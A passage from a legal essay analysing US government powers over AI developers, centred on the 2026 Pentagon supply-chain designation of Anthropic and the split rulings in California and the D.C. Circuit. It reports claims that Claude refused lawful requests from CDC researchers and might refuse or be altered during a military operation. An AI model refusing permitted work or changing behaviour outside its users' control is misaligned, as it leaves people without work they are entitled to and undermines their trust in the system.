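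The government probably has the better argument when an order concerns a military copy of a model. The developer's best evidence would be what the training required. If engineers had to write hundreds of pages explaining why a model should assist with surveillance, that would look more like composing a statement than giving military recruiters access to a campus. The government could much more easily defend an order that only required engineers to remove a filter.

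The positions reverse if the government orders changes to the model the public uses. An order to make Claude more favourable to the administration's policies would affect what millions of people read, and they might well take its answers as Anthropic's own views. If a court accepted that the answers were Anthropic's speech, it would almost certainly strike down the order.

Some conditions on government contracts don't raise this problem. An agency can usually specify the product it wants to buy, and a developer can decline to sell. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't require American groups receiving money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon may choose to buy only models without usage limits, but it probably can't make a supplier publicly endorse autonomous weapons to get a contract.

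Reporting duties also compel speech, although courts are fairly tolerant when a company has to disclose plain facts about its products. The amount of computation used in training is such a fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), however, the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the state was making companies give opinions on controversial subjects. A federal demand for red-team results on hacking would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one asking a developer to explain which political answers it considers biased.

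### Which controls are most exposed to a speech challenge?

The ranking below reflects how likely a court is to find that a control affects speech and how hard the control would then be for the government to defend. The middle positions are uncertain. A control would rank higher if government documents showed that officials disliked the developer's opinions, and retaliation for those opinions would also give the developer a separate claim.

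| Rank | Control | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order not to publish a research paper | The paper is plainly speech, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional |
| 2 | Order to change the opinions of a public model | It looks like viewpoint control and compelled speech, but courts haven't settled whether answers are the developer's speech |
| 3 | Patent secrecy order | It stops an inventor from describing an idea, but the inventor chose to apply for a patent and can seek review and compensation |
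| 4 | Licence for posting training code | Programmers read source code, but the government can defend a rule aimed at what the code does |
| 5 | Order cutting off a hosted model | It stops a huge amount of harmless reading and writing, but *TikTok* may allow intermediate scrutiny |
| 6 | Licence for an open-weight release | Researchers communicate by sharing weights, but the file mainly runs a machine |
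| 7 | Forced retraining of a military copy | Engineers may have to write things they reject, but few people would take the results as the company's views |
| 8 | Duty to report technical facts to the government | It compels speech, but courts tolerate factual disclosures about products |
| 9 | Licence for a private transfer of closed weights | The company is delivering a working product and usually isn't explaining an idea |
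| 10 | Priority access to computing capacity, or possession of a data centre | The government is controlling equipment, so any effect on speech is usually incidental |

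## How much control can officials gain by threat, and how can courts respond?

Officials can often get what they want by threatening to use a power they may not have, because refusing is risky and lawsuits take time. Constitutional rights therefore help a developer only if it can withstand the consequences of asserting them. Courts can block an unlawful order, sometimes within three weeks. But when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, two courts reached opposite results on nearly the same facts. Export orders are harder to challenge than most because Congress exempted them from the usual law on judicial review.

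### Why a doubtful legal power still works

Suppose officials order a laboratory to stop selling a model for a year, which would cost it $200 million. If it disobeys and the courts later uphold the order, it will lose $1 billion in fines, contracts and customers. The expected cost of disobeying is:

probability that the courts uphold the order × $1 billion

If the laboratory sees a 25 percent chance that the order is lawful, disobeying has an expected cost of $250 million. The laboratory does better to obey, even though it thinks the order is probably unlawful. Officials therefore gain something by leaving the limits of a power unclear.

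Officials can also hurt a company without accusing it of breaking any law, because they decide whom to buy from. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, a loss a large laboratory could survive. Losing private customers who also sell to the Pentagon was a greater threat. Over a hundred business customers contacted the company after the blacklisting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it at least half its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

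Other companies notice such episodes. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that it would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August, technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House to keep their federal contracts.

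Delay helps the government too. The June export order against Anthropic ended after 18 days, before any judge could rule on it. By then, the company had made several promises to officials.

### Two designations in one dispute

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic and to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain government contracts on security grounds. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26.

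At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with it. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's cloud computing, are also Pentagon contractors. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic could have lost the computers it needs to operate.

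The formal paperwork followed on March 3 and relied on two statutes. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global supply chain exposed military computers to attack. The statute lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Before acting, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

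The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Pentagon used the section codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier public use of either statute, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

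| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company | None required by the statute | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked for the time being | April 8: left in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: upheld, 2–1 |
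| Next step | Permanent injunction in force | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

### The Pentagon's reasons

The government set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also objected to Anthropic's contract terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an incident in which one of its executives reportedly questioned Claude's use in an operation.

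Anthropic rebutted the claim about disabling Claude by showing that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

The government has a better argument about reliability. If a model refuses a lawful task during a battle, people may die, whether or not its developer meant harm. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or condition access to critical technology creates an operational risk even without intent to sabotage. Military officers would have good reason to avoid such a supplier. But the Pentagon could have avoided Anthropic by buying from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help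 with the transition.

The government's other actions also fit poorly with the idea that Anthropic was dangerous. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 against Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. The government appealed on April 2 but didn't ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

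On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. A supplier who openly insists on a contract term is doing something different, and Lin thought treating stubborn negotiators as potential adversaries would leave the statute with no real limits.

The required findings were also missing. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and didn't discuss alternatives. The government conceded that no statute authorised his ban on all business with Anthropic, but argued that nobody should have read the post announcing it literally. Lin replied that the ban was plainly worded and final, and that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who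 ignored it.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken no action or only interim measures.

### Was the designation retaliation?

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, even if they could lawfully take the same step for another reason. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

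The government answered that this was a contract dispute, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. The timing gives this some support, since Hegseth threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted the terms, and carried out the threat when it refused. The argument also has practical appeal, because if courts rejected it, any contractor could protect itself from losing business by criticising the government during negotiations.

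Lin rejected the answer. Anthropic's limits had been in its contracts for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and in his memorandum, Michael cited its conduct in the press as a reason to distrust it.

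Her strongest evidence is probably the scale of the response. A dispute over military contract terms can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance agency had to stop or why a defense contractor couldn't use Claude for its own office work.

The D.C. Circuit majority found no connection between the FASCSA order and Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, and attributed the order to the company's refusal of a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding on motive. The courts may have differed partly because Lin judged the designation together with two angry posts and a sweeping boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower procurement order.

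### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

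Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion upholding the designation. The statute's wording mattered because FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain requests, whatever the developer's motive.

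The majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence the majority accepted: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The California record makes both incidents look like weaker evidence. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

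Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as section 3252. Her reading seems more natural, since "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and includes malicious tampering. The majority's reading could cover almost any company that decides how its own product works. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that this reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

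The government opposed the rehearing petition on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision.

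### What the designation does now

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's permanent injunction covers the section 3252 designation and the related enforcement, while the Pentagon may use FASCSA to keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts.

Lawyers give contractors slightly different advice. Mondaq notes that a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer directs it to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the order as an active compliance requirement. A cautious contractor might well drop Claude without waiting for instructions, which would give officials more than they ordered.

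Anthropic has survived the pressure so far. It went public on November 19, valued at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That doesn't show the original threat was harmless, because the injunction had blocked the broadest measures within a month. The day after the share sale, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits in the court record.

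### The unpublished framework for releasing models

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 left the AI oversight framework voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration then produced a framework for releasing models but had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto AI model licensing system". Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

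The word "licensing" is accurate only if a laboratory faces consequences for releasing a model without approval. The order creates no penalty for doing so. But after the June shutdown, a laboratory could reasonably fear that officials would find another way to punish it, and it might want to keep its federal contracts, so a request to wait for approval can work much like a rule.

The framework needs very little legal authority while it remains voluntary, because a President can tell agencies to offer testing and a company can agree to it. Officials would need a statute to make approval compulsory, and the order would be evidence that the President hadn't claimed to have one.

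Keeping the terms private can also make them harder to enforce. Under 5 U.S.C. 552, the government generally can't penalise anyone under a rule it should have published but didn't, unless that person had actual notice of the terms. A large laboratory with a copy would probably have had notice. A start-up that had never seen the framework would have a good defence, but it would also have no way of knowing what the framework required.

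The government has some reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of dangerous capabilities and the tests for them could help an attacker. But the government could still publish which models the framework covers, how long a review takes and how a developer can object.

### Export controls as a threat

In October, Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and member of Trump's "super intelligence" task force, vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The Commerce Department would have to impose any export controls, but its export chief had told Congress in July that companies now knew what tools his bureau had.

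Commerce's November rule covered chips and data centres and added no new control on models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone has acted on the threat against a particular laboratory, because an "is informed" letter is private and a laboratory may prefer to settle quietly.

A developer usually can't sue over a remark like Michael's, because courts review decisions and a general warning doesn't yet require anyone to do anything. Coercion aimed at speech is an exception. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a suit claiming that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the NRA because of its views. A developer could use that case if an official threatened it over a critical essay, but it would have more difficulty if the official only demanded early access to a model.

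### Obey first, then sue

The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects companies that receive doubtful orders under the DPA to obey under protest and go to court at once. This usually makes sense for other doubtful orders too, because it avoids most of the penalties and the company bears the cost of obeying only until a judge can rule. Anthropic got its California injunction 17 days after it sued. If the laboratory in the earlier example got one as quickly, it would lose about $9 million in sales rather than $200 million.

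This approach works less well for an order to hand over weights, because copying is hard to undo. The laboratory should seek a hearing before it complies with such an order.

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order, but one issued without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but can last until the case ends. For either, the developer must show that it will probably win and that it faces harm that money can't repair later. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In a military emergency, a developer with a good legal argument can still lose on those two factors.

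Most developers would rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside an agency's action if it exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or lacks a reasoned explanation. The APA doesn't apply to the President personally, so a developer would normally sue the department that carries out his order. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite as precedent a 2021 ruling that blocked the Pentagon from listing the technology company Luokung as a Chinese military company, because the Pentagon had given it no explanation or opportunity to respond.

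The APA also allows judges to reject an official reason that is plainly a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court did so when the Commerce Secretary gave a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

### Why an export order is harder to challenge

Exporters can't make most of these arguments because Congress, in Section 4821 of Title 50, exempted functions under ECRA from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. A developer that receives an "is informed" letter therefore can't ask a judge to set it aside under the APA on the ground that Commerce ignored a milder alternative or gave a weak explanation. The government can defend the exemption by arguing that export decisions depend on intelligence and diplomacy, which judges know little about.

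Courts can sometimes hear constitutional challenges to agency decisions that they can't review under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee said that the agency had dismissed him for being gay. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the dismissal under the APA but could bring constitutional claims, because Congress hadn't clearly excluded them. A developer could similarly challenge an export order as a prior restraint, retaliation or a denial of due process.

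The developer could also argue that Commerce had acted outside its statute. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), an appeals court accepted that such claims could be brought despite a similar exemption in an older export law. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that this kind of claim requires an agency to have violated a specific statutory prohibition, and compared it to a "Hail Mary pass". The argument that using a hosted model isn't an export would be strong in an ordinary APA case, but it might not meet that standard, because the government could reply that even a mistaken reading of "export" doesn't violate a specific prohibition.

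A developer could get a fuller hearing by disobeying and waiting for a civil penalty, because ECRA requires a formal agency hearing before Commerce can impose one. Few companies would take that risk, because they could also face criminal penalties.

The exemption makes Michael's threat more effective. If Commerce punished an uncooperative laboratory by restricting its model but gave national security as the reason, the laboratory couldn't use the census ruling to challenge that reason as a pretext. It would have to prove a constitutional violation such as retaliation. Michael's interview would be useful evidence, but the laboratory would still have to show that officials were punishing its speech rather than its refusal to help. Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed on that question.

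### Evidence the developer can't see

Due process gives a developer a right to some explanation even when a statute doesn't mention one. The leading case is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). The committee reviews foreign purchases for security risks. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the statute barred courts from reviewing his decision.

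The D.C. Circuit held that the bar on judicial review didn't prevent Ralls from challenging the fairness of the procedure. Ralls had property rights in the projects, so the government had to tell it about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court didn't give Ralls access to classified evidence or question the President's judgment about security. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

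The same court applied similar requirements in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. Lin relied on both cases in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon's memorandum rested on a mistake about how Claude works, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had been shown the memorandum. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held in September that skipping the notice FASCSA requires was harmless, because a reply wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning seriously threatens *Ralls*, because an official who has already made up his mind can nearly always say that a hearing would have changed nothing.

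Under *Ralls*, Anthropic could have argued in June that Commerce owed it the unclassified evidence about its safeguards. Officials would have replied that the danger was urgent. Urgency can justify acting before sharing the evidence, but it's a poor reason to withhold it for the next two weeks, when the company was trying to repair the fault.

Classified evidence is harder to handle fairly. Judges can read it privately and rely on it without showing it to the company, which must then answer accusations it can only guess at. Giving the company an unclassified summary, or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, would reduce the unfairness. Section 3252 also bars certain challenges when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its decision, although Endrias and Rozenshtein doubt that the bar covers constitutional claims. The bar didn't matter in Anthropic's case, because the government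 filed the whole record publicly.

The state secrets privilege removes evidence from a case altogether. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court required the department head to claim the privilege formally after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, sometimes without examining the evidence.

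The result can depend on who already holds the disputed property. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted about $1.35 billion back. The contractors blamed the Navy for withholding secret technology from them, and wanted more money. Because courts could not examine that claim without risking state secrets, the Supreme Court left the contractors with the money they had already received, but nothing more. A similar result in a contract dispute over model weights would favour the laboratory if the Pentagon had not yet obtained a copy, and the Pentagon if it had.
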